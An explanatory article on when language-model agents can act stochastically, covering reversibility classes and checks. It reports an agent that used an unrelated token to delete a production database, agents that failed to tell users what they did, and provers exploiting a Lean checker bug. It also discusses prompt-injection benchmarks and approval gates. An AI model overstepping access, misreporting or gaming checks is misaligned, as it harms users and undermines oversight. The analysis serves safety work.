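# Which computer tasks tolerate stochastic execution and which demand determinism

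## What stochastic and deterministic execution mean

Stochastic execution means carrying out a computer operation using a language model's output, which can differ between runs on the same input. Deterministic execution means carrying it out with an ordinary program, which gives the same result whenever the input and stored state are the same. Until the early 2020s, people or ordinary programs did nearly all computer work. Language models now do some of it as agents, which use tools to run commands, edit files and send messages. Each tool call is a request to a program that reads or changes something. That program may be deterministic even though the model's request is not. For example, a delete command always deletes the file it is given, but the model chooses which file.

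Microsoft's advice on COPILOT, a former Excel function, illustrates the difference. The function sent a prompt and a range of cells to a language model and put the reply in the sheet. Microsoft recommended it for summarising a column of customer feedback, but told users to keep to SUM and the other built-in formulas for adding up a column of numbers and for "any task requiring accuracy or reproducibility". The function never left preview, and Microsoft's *COPILOT Function* records its withdrawal on 14 September 2026, with the same kinds of job moving to a chat pane. The advice still applies because two summaries of forty comments can differ in every sentence and both be good, whereas a column of numbers has only one total.

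### How a model produces its output

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software around the model turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A reply of 500 tokens takes 500 draws, and each depends on all the earlier ones.

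Temperature is the setting that controls how far the draw favours the top scores. If token $i$ has score $z_i$ and the temperature is $T$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

If three candidate tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at temperature $T = 1$ are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At $T = 0.5$, the top token's probability rises to 87%, and it approaches 100% as $T$ approaches zero. At $T = 0$, the software picks the highest-scoring token without sampling.

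Setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee the same reply every time, although in principle it should and many developers have assumed that it does. Older documentation from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned that results would not be fully deterministic even at 0.0. The random draw itself is not the obstacle, because computers use pseudo-random generators, which produce the same numbers again from the same starting value, or seed. OpenAI's *reproducible outputs with the seed parameter*, a guide first published in 2023, describes a setting that let developers fix that seed, but OpenAI promised only a "best effort", with a small chance of different replies even when every visible setting matched.

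### Why output varies at temperature zero

The remaining variation comes from arithmetic. Computers store most fractions with a limited number of digits and round after every operation, so the order of additions can change the last digits of a sum. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. SUM in a spreadsheet also rounds, but it adds the cells in a fixed order, so it rounds the same way each time.

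A model's scores come from very long sums, which graphics processors (GPUs) split into pieces and compute in parallel. How a GPU splits a sum depends on how much other work it has. Servers group requests from many users into a batch, whose size varies with traffic. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with a sum of four numbers. With one request in the batch, the GPU divides the sum between two processors and computes (a + b) + (c + d). With four requests, it gives each processor whole sums, and the same sum is computed as a + b + c + d. The two results can differ in their last bits, so a request's scores can depend on how many other requests arrive at the same time.

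Such differences are tiny and usually change nothing, but when two tokens have nearly equal scores, a change in the last digits can swap their order. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time on a small Llama model, then ran them again under ordinary server load. The two replies to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, then differed almost completely after the first mismatch, because every later token depends on the changed one.

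*God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) separates this batch-dependent variation from true run-to-run variation, in which the same input in the same batch gives different results. Run-to-run variation is uncommon in current models, so the computation is mostly deterministic for a given batch. Users still see variation because the batch acts as a second input that they cannot see or set. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks, the choice of sub-network can also depend on the other requests in the batch, as *DiFR* (2025) points out.

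Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines made this explanation widely known with *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published on the company's research blog, *Connectionism*, on 10 September 2025. They sent a large Qwen3 model 1,000 identical requests for a text about the physicist Richard Feynman at temperature zero and got 80 distinct replies. The replies were all identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as Queens, New York, and 8 as New York City, both of which are true. The team then rewrote the GPU routines so that each adds up its numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, a property they named batch invariance. With the new routines, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the change increased the run time from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible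 RL Training* (2025) cites this 61.5% slowdown as the figure to improve on.

### Deterministic inference in 2026

The fix spread quickly among people who run open-weight models on their own machines. LMSYS, the group behind the serving program SGLang, added it within two weeks. In its test of 50 trials per prompt, ordinary mode gave up to 18 distinct outputs and deterministic mode gave one. The average slowdown fell to about 34%. SGLang also ties the random draw to a seed for each request, so replies repeat even above temperature zero. vLLM, the other widely used open serving program, has a similar mode, which vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still labels beta.

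How much the guarantee slows a server depends heavily on the workload. Gond and colleagues measured 931 tokens per second on a server handling eleven requests. When one request required determinism, all eleven had to use the slower routines, and the rate fell to about 415. Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74%. Both groups propose methods that reduce the slowdown. *CoRun* pads the batch to a constant size so that the standard fast routines always split their sums the same way. *LLM-42* generates text at full speed, then replays it in fixed-size windows only for requests that require determinism. If the two results differ, it rolls back to the last matching token.

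Existing deterministic modes also guarantee less than their names suggest. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) compared raw scores bit by bit while varying the batch, how the server split long prompts, and its reuse of earlier work. vLLM's batch-invariant mode matched in every comparison on Llama 3.1 8B. On Gemma 3 4B, which is not on vLLM's list of validated models, it matched in at most 242 of 296 comparisons across batches and in none of 90 across ways of splitting the prompt. Such mismatches don't always change the wording of the reply. The group's own server, for which they provide machine-checked proofs, matched in all 5,488 comparisons on seven models but ran slower than SGLang's deterministic mode. Guarantees like these also apply only to a fixed setup. *CoRun*'s, for example, does not extend across different GPUs, software versions or number formats.

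Customers of the large hosted models have less control. Anthropic tells developers to leave out temperature and related sampling settings for Claude Fable 5.2, and some values return an error. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a user reports that GPT-5 nano rejected a temperature of 0.1 and accepted only the default of 1. Developers who build on these services in 2026 should plan for output that varies. Where a deterministic mode exists, LMSYS recommends it mainly for debugging and reproducibility, and Gond and colleagues find it is used mostly for debugging and verification.

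### Four things people mean by determinism

People who ask for a deterministic system may want repeatability, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. Or they may want correctness, an error rate that cannot exceed a limit fixed in advance, or a record that lets an auditor establish what the system received and did. A system can have any one of these without the others.

A repeatable system can still be wrong. Qin and colleagues note that a server could satisfy their formal definition while producing the wrong tokens. A server that answered every prompt with the letter A would pass. If a model on a deterministic server reads 03/04 as 4 March when the sender meant 3 April, it will misread that message the same way every time. This helps a developer trace the fault, but running the request twice and comparing the results won't reveal the error, because both runs will give the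 same wrong date. Outputs can also vary and still be correct, as with the Feynman replies, which diverged at the 103rd token but were right in both versions. Repeatability also applies only when the input is exactly the same, which is rare for an agent because the clock, the inbox and the folder listing have all changed since the last run.

Conventional software can also be consistently wrong. Horizon, the accounting system that the UK Post Office introduced in its branches from 1999, reported shortfalls that did not exist, and the Post Office held the sub-postmasters who ran the branches liable for the money. By 2015 courts had convicted more than 900 people in cases that drew on its figures. In 2019 the High Court examined Horizon's faults in *Bates v Post Office*. One fault, named after the branch at Dalmellington in Scotland, left a screen open after the user had confirmed a delivery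 of cash, and each further press of Enter recorded the same delivery again. The program followed its instructions every time. English law presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it was not, so courts relied on Horizon's presumed reliability when they should have required proof that its figures were correct.

A program that makes random choices can still give a very strong guarantee. The Miller–Rabin test, which cryptographic software uses to find large prime numbers, is random by design. To test an odd number $n$, the program writes $n - 1$ as $2^s d$ with $d$ odd, picks a random base $a$ between 2 and $n - 2$, and computes $a^d$ modulo $n$. It then squares the result up to $s - 1$ times, modulo $n$. If the first value is 1, or if any value in the sequence is $n - 1$, then $n$ passes the round. Otherwise $n$ is certainly composite.

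The Miller-Rabin test uses randomly chosen bases to check whether a number $n$ is prime. For $n = 221$, $n - 1 = 2^2 \times 55$, so the test raises a base to the powers 55 and 110 modulo 221. The number passes if the first result is 1 or either result is 220. Base 174 gives 47 and 220, so 221 passes even though it is 13 × 17. Base 137 gives 188 and 205, so 221 fails. Michael Rabin proved in 1980 that at most a quarter of the bases give a false pass for any composite number. After $k$ rounds with independently chosen bases, a composite number passes with probability at most $4^{-k}$, which is about 1 in a trillion for $k = 20$. A deterministic polynomial-time test that is never wrong has existed since 2002, but it is much slower, and programmers use the random test in practice.

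No theorem of this kind bounds a language model's error, and repeated runs cannot be relied on to provide such a bound. If a model gets a quarter of a set of test questions wrong, twenty runs would reduce the error as in Miller–Rabin only if, on every question, each run failed independently with probability of at most a quarter. But the model might always fail on the same quarter of the questions and never on the rest, in which case all twenty runs would return the same wrong answer to each of those questions. A single "composite" result from Miller–Rabin is also conclusive, whereas if twenty runs of a model give different answers, someone still has to work out which is right. A model's error rate has to be measured, and the measurement holds for tasks like those in the test. Agents given the same task several times often succeed on some runs and fail on others, so a single trial is weak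 evidence of their reliability.

Whether a record can be audited depends on what the system stores. An auditor can learn what happened from a log of the input, the model version, the output and the resulting change, even if no rerun would reproduce it. If execution is also repeatable, the auditor can run the request again and confirm that the stated model produced the logged output. *DiFR* describes how simple this check becomes when the model, software and device are all fixed, and how seldom real deployments meet that condition. Deterministic code does not guarantee a trustworthy record. Horizon kept extensive logs, yet the High Court found that staff at Fujitsu, its supplier, could insert or change branch transactions remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge.

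### Three ways to carry out an operation

Once we separate these four wishes, the useful decision is where in an operation the model's output should take effect. The step at which a proposed action becomes a real one is called the commit. There are three arrangements, and a single expense claim can contain all of them.

- **Run directly.** The model's output takes effect with no check in between. The model files a receipt under "travel", and nobody looks before the label is saved. Experiments that run a model in place of a whole program belong here as well.
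- **Propose and check.** The model suggests an action, and a person or a checker decides whether it takes effect. A checker is an ordinary program that accepts or rejects by fixed rules. The model reads the amount off the receipt, for instance, and the checker lets the claim through only if the card statement shows the same amount.
- **Program only.** An ordinary program carries out the operation, as when a formula adds up the month's claims. A model may have helped to write the formula, but no model runs when the total is computed.

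The choice between these arrangements depends on three questions. The first is whether the action can be undone. An action is reversible if the person or system that took it can fully restore the earlier state, such as by moving a file back to its original folder. An action is compensable if it cannot be undone but a second action can offset it, as a refund offsets a wrong charge. An irreversible action can be neither undone nor offset. For example, no later message can make a password secret again after it has been sent to a mailing list.

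Whether a task tolerates stochastic execution depends partly on whether the result can be checked, and by what. A line of code can compare an amount with a card statement, while judging whether a summary is fair may take a reader as long as writing one. It also depends on how much harm an error does and how often the operation runs. Mislabelling one receipt in a hundred is a nuisance in a small office, but the same error rate across a million payments produces ten thousand wrong payments. None of these considerations depends on whether the model would give the same output twice.

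## Grading an action by whether it can be undone

Whether anyone can undo an action depends on what the system stored beforehand, the actor's permissions and who has already seen the result. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) use these factors to grade agents' actions into five classes and suggest a policy for each.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
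| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside the agent changes | Reading a file | Act |
| R1, restorable | The actor puts back a recorded earlier state that no outsider has seen change | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known second action reaches an acceptable state at a limited cost | Booking a ticket with a fixed cancellation fee | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
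| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Removing a colleague's access to a system | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing recalls or offsets the effect | Sending a document to a customer | Never act without authorisation |

R1 corresponds to reversible actions, R2 to compensable ones and R4 to irreversible ones. R3 covers actions that may be reversible, but not by the actor alone.

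The class measures how recoverable an action is, not how much harm it does. Sending a thank-you note to a customer is R4 but almost never matters, while a large payment to the wrong supplier may be R2 and still leave a firm short of cash for a week. Grading an action this way also assumes that the tool does what the agent asked.

An action belongs in R1 only if it meets three conditions:

- The system recorded the earlier state in full, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
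- The actor can already write that state back, without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An audit log of salary changes, for example, may contain the old figure, but an agent can't restore it without permission to edit salaries. Restoring it also doesn't recover money that payroll has already paid out.

The whole scheme can be applied to a tool call in five steps:

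1. List every effect the call will have if it succeeds: data it changes, people it informs, money it moves, other programs it triggers. If there are none, the call is R0.
2. Grade any deliberate delivery of content to outsiders as R4, even if the sender can delete the stored message afterwards.
3. Grade any change to access rights, credentials, the availability of a service or the physical world as at least R3.
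4. For each remaining effect, check the three conditions. If they all hold, it is R1. If not, it is R2 where a known second action offsets it at a limited cost, R3 where recovery needs another person or open-ended effort, and R4 where no recovery exists.
5. Give the call the highest class among its effects. If the effects are unknown, use R4.

A call's arguments can justify a lower class than the tool's usual one, but only if the call has a narrow form that someone has shown to be safe. Beginning with SELECT does not make a database query read-only, because the query can call a function that changes data. An operator can also lower an action to R1 by saving the earlier state first, though this does not lower the class of a disclosure. The program must confirm that the saved copy exists before making the call, and use the higher class if it does not.

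### Restoring and compensating

The difference between R1 and R2 comes from database research. A database transaction is a group of changes that take effect together or not at all, and until it commits, the database can discard it. Long transactions hold data that shorter ones are waiting for. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, called a saga. Each part commits on its own, and other users' transactions can run in between. The database guarantees that either every part completes or compensating transactions amend what the finished parts did.

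The drawback is that other people can see and use the results of a saga's early parts before it ends. Suppose an agent books the last seat on a flight and then finds that every hotel is full. Cancelling the flight returns the fare less a fee, but it doesn't help another traveller who wanted that seat and has already paid more elsewhere.

Sometimes undoing an action leaves only a trivial difference. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent created a table in SQLite, a small database program, and then deleted the table. Because the table numbered its rows automatically, SQLite had also created an internal table to keep count, which remained, empty, after the deletion. The database was not restored exactly, but most users would accept the result, which makes the action R2.

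A compensation is also an action, so it can fail. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that a compensation needs its own permissions and may leave some outside consequences in place. The agent must also know whether the original action happened. An error from a remote service does not prove that nothing took effect. For example, a payment request can time out after the bank has processed it, and an agent that assumes failure and tries again pays twice. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running and remember earlier work, lists such duplicates among the failures that follow a restart. Of the 435 works it covers, only 27 provide any rollback mechanism.

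If a language model chooses the compensation, the undo becomes stochastic as well as the action. SagaLLM, a framework that applies sagas to agents, uses a model to find the compensating operation for each tool, and *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) lists this among its weaknesses because the model can invent one. A developer can avoid this by pairing each action with its compensation in advance, such as "book" with "cancel", and testing the pairs. Even a perfect list can't undo an irreversible message once it has been sent, so *Atomix* (2026) describes a system that holds such effects back until the rest of the transaction is ready to commit.

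Researchers disagree about where email belongs. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses four classes much like R0, R1, R2 and R4, and counts a sent email as compensable because the sender can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi count it as irreversible. Most of the difference comes from the email's content, since a second email can correct a wrong meeting time but can't undo the leak of a password. Someone who grades an email tool in advance has not seen the messages it will send, so R4 is the safer starting point. A narrower tool that can only send meeting times to colleagues could reasonably get a lower class.

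### When an undo erases later work

Undoing an action can cause harm even when there is a complete record of the earlier state, because other people may have built on the change in the meantime. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with files, the version-control program Git, and SQLite.

In the file test, an agent made a mistaken edit to one paragraph and a second writer then edited another. Restoring the saved copy removed both edits in all four test files. A more cautious program restored the copy only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit, so it kept the second writer's work but left the mistake for a person to fix. A three-way merge compared the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, and removed only the agent's change. When both edits fell on the same line, the merge could not separate them and stopped.

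Git stores a project's history as a chain of commits, each a snapshot of the files. The documented undo for an agent's commit is a "soft reset" to the commit before the latest one, which works only while the agent's commit is the latest. If a colleague has committed since, the same command removes the colleague's commit from the branch and leaves the agent's in place, although the colleague's file survives on disk. Checking first that the agent's commit is still the latest prevents this. When a commit completed a merge of two branches, the soft reset restored the files but lost the markers recording that a merge was in progress. The draft R1 label for Git commits therefore holds only under conditions it did not state.

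The SQLite test shows why comparing a database with its starting state is a poor way to check an undo. An agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and the undo deleted the table. The database then matched its original state exactly, so the undo would have passed the check even though the added row was lost.

The SQLite tool committed each update before it returned, so a later ROLLBACK command could not undo changes to existing rows. A conditional reverse update worked instead, restoring the old value only where the row still held the agent's value. If another user had changed the row since, the command matched no rows and the newer value stayed in place.

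These small tests used synthetic data and covered 16 Git and SQLite scenarios, each with two sets of text. The later edits always finished before the undo began, so the tests do not cover two programs writing at the same time. They are still enough to disprove a general claim that the documented undo works. They also mean that an R1 grade can lapse, because an edit that an agent can safely reverse at first may need a person's judgement once a colleague has worked on the same line.

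Whether an action can be undone also depends on the surrounding software, so the command "close tab" doesn't fit into a single class. When Waghmare and Sufi closed a browser tab with unsaved text in a plain form field and then reopened it, Chromium and Firefox restored the text, but Safari did not. All three browsers lost unsaved text in a rich-text editor.

### How far to trust the labels

Waghmare and Sufi applied their scheme to 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They drafted the labels with AI assistance, placing 333 tools in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4.

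MCP lets developers attach hints to a tool, such as whether it only reads, can destroy data or deals with the outside world. Using these hints in place of grading would give some tools a different grade. Waghmare and Sufi could compare hints with labels for 481 tools, and the two differed for 118 of them. One reason is that no combination of hints means "compensable", so the hints disagreed with the label for every R2 tool. For 61 tools, the difference would change whether the agent has to ask for approval. Only the labels would require approval for 20 of these, and only the hints would require it for the other 41. The labels are drafts, so the comparison doesn't show which is right in any given case.

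A review of 150 tools gives some idea of how firm the labels are. Sufi, one of the two authors, rated 148 of them. His ratings matched the draft for 75 tools, were higher for 67 and were lower for six. However, 139 of the ratings were AI suggestions that he approved in batches, and at least one suggestion was plainly mistaken because it overlooked an option that writes a file. The review is therefore not independent evidence, and its match rate of about 51% doesn't measure the scheme's accuracy or how often two people would agree.

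The review kept 28 of 34 R0 labels and 30 of 34 R4 labels, but only one of 31 R1 labels. It moved 15 of the other R1 labels to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. Some of these changes come from an ambiguity in the rules. If an edit to a shared document also sends its followers a notification, the scheme grades only the edit, whereas a strict reader would say that outsiders have now seen the change. Reading and disclosing are easy to recognise, but whether an action is "restorable" depends on permissions and observers that a tool's description seldom mentions. An operator should therefore check an R1 label against the actual system.

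Labels of this kind can also affect users' confidence. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that marks an agent's on-screen actions as reversible, compensatable or irreversible and offers only the recovery steps that the application supports. When 37 people viewed the same recorded executions in this interface and in an ordinary chat window, they trusted the new interface more and felt more able to recover from errors with it, although the outcomes were identical. Other features of the interface may have contributed, but a wrong label could give users unwarranted confidence.

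Waghmare and Sufi also tested the scheme as a gate that makes an agent wait for approval before any action graded R2 or above. They replayed 2,158 recorded runs of agents based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. About half the runs came from AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the data an agent reads, and half from τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. The planted attack had succeeded in 47 runs, and they could identify the action responsible in 29 of those. The gate would have stopped all 29, while a simple rule that asks for approval before every write would have stopped 18. On 1,209 runs without an attack, the gate would have asked for approval 1,904 times and the rule 1,895 times.

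The gate caught 11 more attacks than the simple rule only because it treated a visit to a web page as a possible leak once the agent had read any data. The address an agent requests can itself carry data out. When Waghmare and Sufi counted web visits as ordinary reads, the gate stopped 18 of the 29 attacks, the same as the simple rule. The replay is a good reason to watch what an agent can disclose while it seems only to read, but it does not show that five classes stop more attacks than a plain division into reads and writes.

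The gate would also interrupt much legitimate work. Its 1,904 requests cover 22% of the calls in the harmless runs, and only 119 of the 770 successful harmless runs would have finished without a request. Because these runs were recordings, they can't show what the agents would have done after a pause or whether people would have answered the requests well.

### Searching for an inverse at run time

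A fixed label cannot account for the system's state at the moment of the call. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that looks for a way to undo each change before an agent makes it. For each tool, a person first records which other tool reverses or compensates for it, and under what conditions. Before a call, the program checks these entries against the current database, without using a language model, and assembles a sequence of undo steps.

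Each step gets a score between 0 and 1. An exact inverse scores $w$, the curator's confidence in the entry. An inverse that works only under some condition scores $w$ if the condition holds now and 0 otherwise. A compensation scores $w(1-\ell)$, where $\ell$ represents what it fails to recover, such as a cancellation fee. Steps that use something up for good or affect the outside world score 0. The score of a sequence $\pi$ is that of its weakest step $u$:

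$$\phi(\pi) = \min_{u \in \pi} \phi(u).$$

*POLAR* rejects the call if it finds no complete sequence or if the score is below 0.80. A compensation with $w = 0.9$ and $\ell = 0.1$ scores 0.81 and passes, but raising $\ell$ to 0.2 lowers the score to 0.72, which fails.

Kang and colleagues tested this on τ²-bench with six models in three domains, attempting 150 runs for each of the 18 combinations. Average task reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose in eight combinations. Four of the six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on airline tasks. Results on retail tasks were poor, with the reward of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120B falling from 0.455 to 0.213. For that model, *POLAR* most often blocked the tools for returning and exchanging delivered orders, which may be what the customer had asked for.

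The airline gains may have little to do with finding inverses. In a test with one model, Kang and colleagues removed every kind of entry except exact inverses. The airline list contained no exact inverses, so the program refused nearly every change. This version gained 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. A weak agent that makes many wrong bookings can improve its score by making fewer bookings. Kang and colleagues never ran the undo sequences in their tests. They measured completed tasks and did not record which blocked calls would have done harm.

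The retail result is relevant to how a reversibility grade should be used. An action that nobody can undo may still be the right one, and refusing it fails the customer who wants it. When an action is graded as hard to undo, it is therefore better to ask the user for confirmation than to refuse. *POLAR* has a mode that does this, but Kang and colleagues report no reliable comparison between it and outright refusal.

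### How often agents take irreversible actions

Benchmarks contain only the actions their designers chose, so measuring actual use requires other data. The largest set of figures comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). The company randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which other firms' software uses to access Claude, and had Claude classify each call from its context. Only 0.8% of the calls, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% of all sampled calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way.

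The figures on human involvement are probably too high. When Anthropic checked the classifications by hand, it found that Claude had sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, for instance because a person had written the text an agent was processing. Claude reported human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, new users let every action run without approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so many of them seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That works better for actions they can reverse, because interrupting after an irreversible action is too late.

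The 0.8% figure is uncertain. Claude judged each call separately, and privacy rules prevented staff from inspecting the underlying data. The category is so rare that if Claude had wrongly flagged just one harmless call in 200, false alarms would make up more than half of the flagged calls. Missed cases would make the figure too low. The sample covers one company's customers in late 2025 and early 2026, nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, and some were tests with no real effects.

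The 0.8% is a share of tool calls, while the 21% in Waghmare and Sufi's registry (115 of 536 tools graded R4) is a share of tools, so the two figures don't conflict. Suppose an agent has five tools, four for reading and editing files and one for sending email, and makes 500 calls in a day, four of them emails. One of its five tools (20%) is irreversible, but only 0.8% of its calls are. The registry counts each tool once, however often agents use it, and grades it by the broadest effect it can have. Anthropic counted every call, and Claude judged what each one appeared to do.

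Confusing the share of tools with the share of calls also leads to mistakes in theory. Zhai and colleagues define a task's reversibility ratio, $\rho$, as the share of its available tools that have no effect or an exact inverse. They argue that an agent taking $n$ steps should expect at least $(1-\rho)n$ steps that it cannot freely undo. For the agent with five tools, that would be at least 100 of its 500 calls, but the true number is four. The formula holds only if the tools that cannot be freely undone make up at least as large a share of the calls as they do of the available tools.

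The share of tools shows how many need a rule before an agent goes into service, and the share of calls shows how often a person would have to approve an action. At Anthropic's average rate, an agent that makes 250 calls a day would take two irreversible actions, which a person could easily review, but an agent that answers customers' emails would take far more.

### The same deletion with and without an undo

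An action's grade can depend heavily on the system around it. PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental firms, kept its database with Railway, a cloud hosting company. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes how a coding agent deleted that database on 24 April 2026. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It ran into a problem with its credentials, found an access token in an unrelated file and used Railway's API to delete the storage volume that held the live data. The deletion took nine seconds, and the newest backup PocketOS could still reach was three months old.

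The next morning, customers came to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reported that Railway did recover it, apparently in full.

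Railway already let users who deleted a volume in the web dashboard reverse the deletion within 48 hours. Its API, however, deleted volumes immediately and had no undo, Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains in the company's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Within a week, Railway gave the API the same 48-hour delay, according to its *Changelog #0288*.

Under the five-class scheme, the deletion through the API was at best R3, because only Railway's staff could restore the data. Crane believed that the volume's backups had been deleted with it, but Abdelwahab later said that the deletion made them look unavailable in the dashboard. Either way, PocketOS could not use them, and a backup that the actor cannot find or reach does not make an action restorable.

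With the 48-hour delay, deleting an unused volume through the API can qualify as R1 until the delay ends. Deleting a volume that a live service depends on is still R3, because the service stops as soon as the data is gone. Undoing the deletion on Saturday afternoon would have restored the bookings, but the rental firms would still have lost the morning.

Zhai and colleagues argue that only changing the tools, not improving the model or its planning, can make an action easier to undo once it has been taken. Railway's repair fits that argument. A better model might make fewer wrong deletions, but those it did make would have been just as hard to reverse through the old API. The token also mattered because it gave access to everything in the account. A token limited to the staging environment could not have touched the live volume.

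A time-limited undo also depends on someone noticing the mistake. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, because the loss of a whole database is hard to miss. Smaller errors are easier to overlook, and agents do not reliably report them. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), agents received tool results that left out relevant information, such as a second matching record. In one version of the test, four of 13 agents went ahead 21 to 44 percentage points more often when the action could be undone. In another version, 11 of the 12 agents that acted told the user in no more than half of the runs in which they acted. The "act, then notify" policy for R1 is therefore safer if an ordinary program sends the notice from the log of tool calls and includes the undo deadline.

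## Grading a task by how well its result can be checked

Undoing a mistake helps only if someone notices it in time, which depends on what check is available. A complete check shows whether a result meets its stated requirement. A partial check catches only some wrong results. If neither exists, a reader has to judge the result.

| Check | What a pass establishes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | The result meets the stated requirement | Multiplying two factors back together; running a formal proof through a proof checker |
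| Partial | The result is free of the errors that the check covers | Running a program's tests; comparing an invoice's line items with its total |
| Judgement only | A reader approved of the result | Deciding whether a summary is fair |

Many outputs need more than one kind of check. A program can confirm that every figure in a summary also appears in the original report, but a person still has to decide whether the summary leaves out something important.

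### Complete checks and repeated attempts

RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers that multiply to give a larger one. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two 135-digit factors of a 270-digit challenge number. Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to GPUs. According to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026), the computation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. That is equivalent to about 1,100 GPUs running continuously for the ten days.

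Anyone can check the factors of RSA-896 in under a second by multiplying them. The last three digits can be checked by hand, since the factors end in 919 and 489, 919 × 489 = 449,391, and RSA-896 ends in 391. That check is only partial, because a random wrong product would pass it about once in a thousand times. Comparing all 270 digits is a complete check, so nobody has to read or trust Claude's code to accept the factors. Ivezic (2026) notes in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that a mistake in the code could only have wasted time on GPUs that were otherwise idle.

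With a complete check, a program can keep asking the model for answers until one passes. Computer scientists call this a Las Vegas algorithm, meaning that chance affects how long it takes but not whether its answer is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the loop needs $1/p$ attempts on average, and the chance that $n$ attempts all fail is $(1-p)^n$. At $p = 0.1$, the average is ten attempts, and the chance that 50 attempts all fail is about 0.5%.

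The loop is safe only if failed attempts have no outside effects. A program can discard failed draft proofs, but it can't recall emails the model has already sent. The loop also needs a limit on attempts, because the model may never succeed on some inputs.

A task whose results can be checked completely can tolerate a low success rate, as mathematics shows. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it produced something worth publishing on roughly 9% of them. Each result took, on average, computation equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro use, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

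Many of the results came with a proof in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. A formal proof breaks an argument into steps so basic that Lean's kernel, a small program, can verify each one. Leech and colleagues report complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results, while Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share at about a third.

Without a formal proof, mathematicians depend on careful reading to find errors. OpenAI withdrew three of 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them because of a sign error in an argument (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Lean's kernel would reject a step that depended on a wrong sign, but human readers often miss such errors. When the company Axiom Math formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a proof that fills tens of thousands of pages, it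 found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers, Quanta Magazine reports.

### Checking the intended statement

A complete check covers only the requirement that someone wrote down. Lean defines both 2 − 3 and 2/0 as 0 for natural numbers, so a formal statement can look right and mean something else. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, audited five widely used collections of Lean problems. Their programs flagged 4,833 possible faults and produced machine-checkable evidence for 398 of them. These counts include several versions of the same collections, so they are not an error rate. One problem had contradictory assumptions, from which anything follows, so a model could "prove" it without doing the intended mathematics.

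Software around the kernel can also fail. Before version 4.20.0, a bug in Lean let one command report success without a normal kernel check, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that at least three proofs credited to the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on it. They expect models trained by reward to exploit any such loophole that raises their score. Repeated attempts increase the risk, since each one is another chance to find the loophole.

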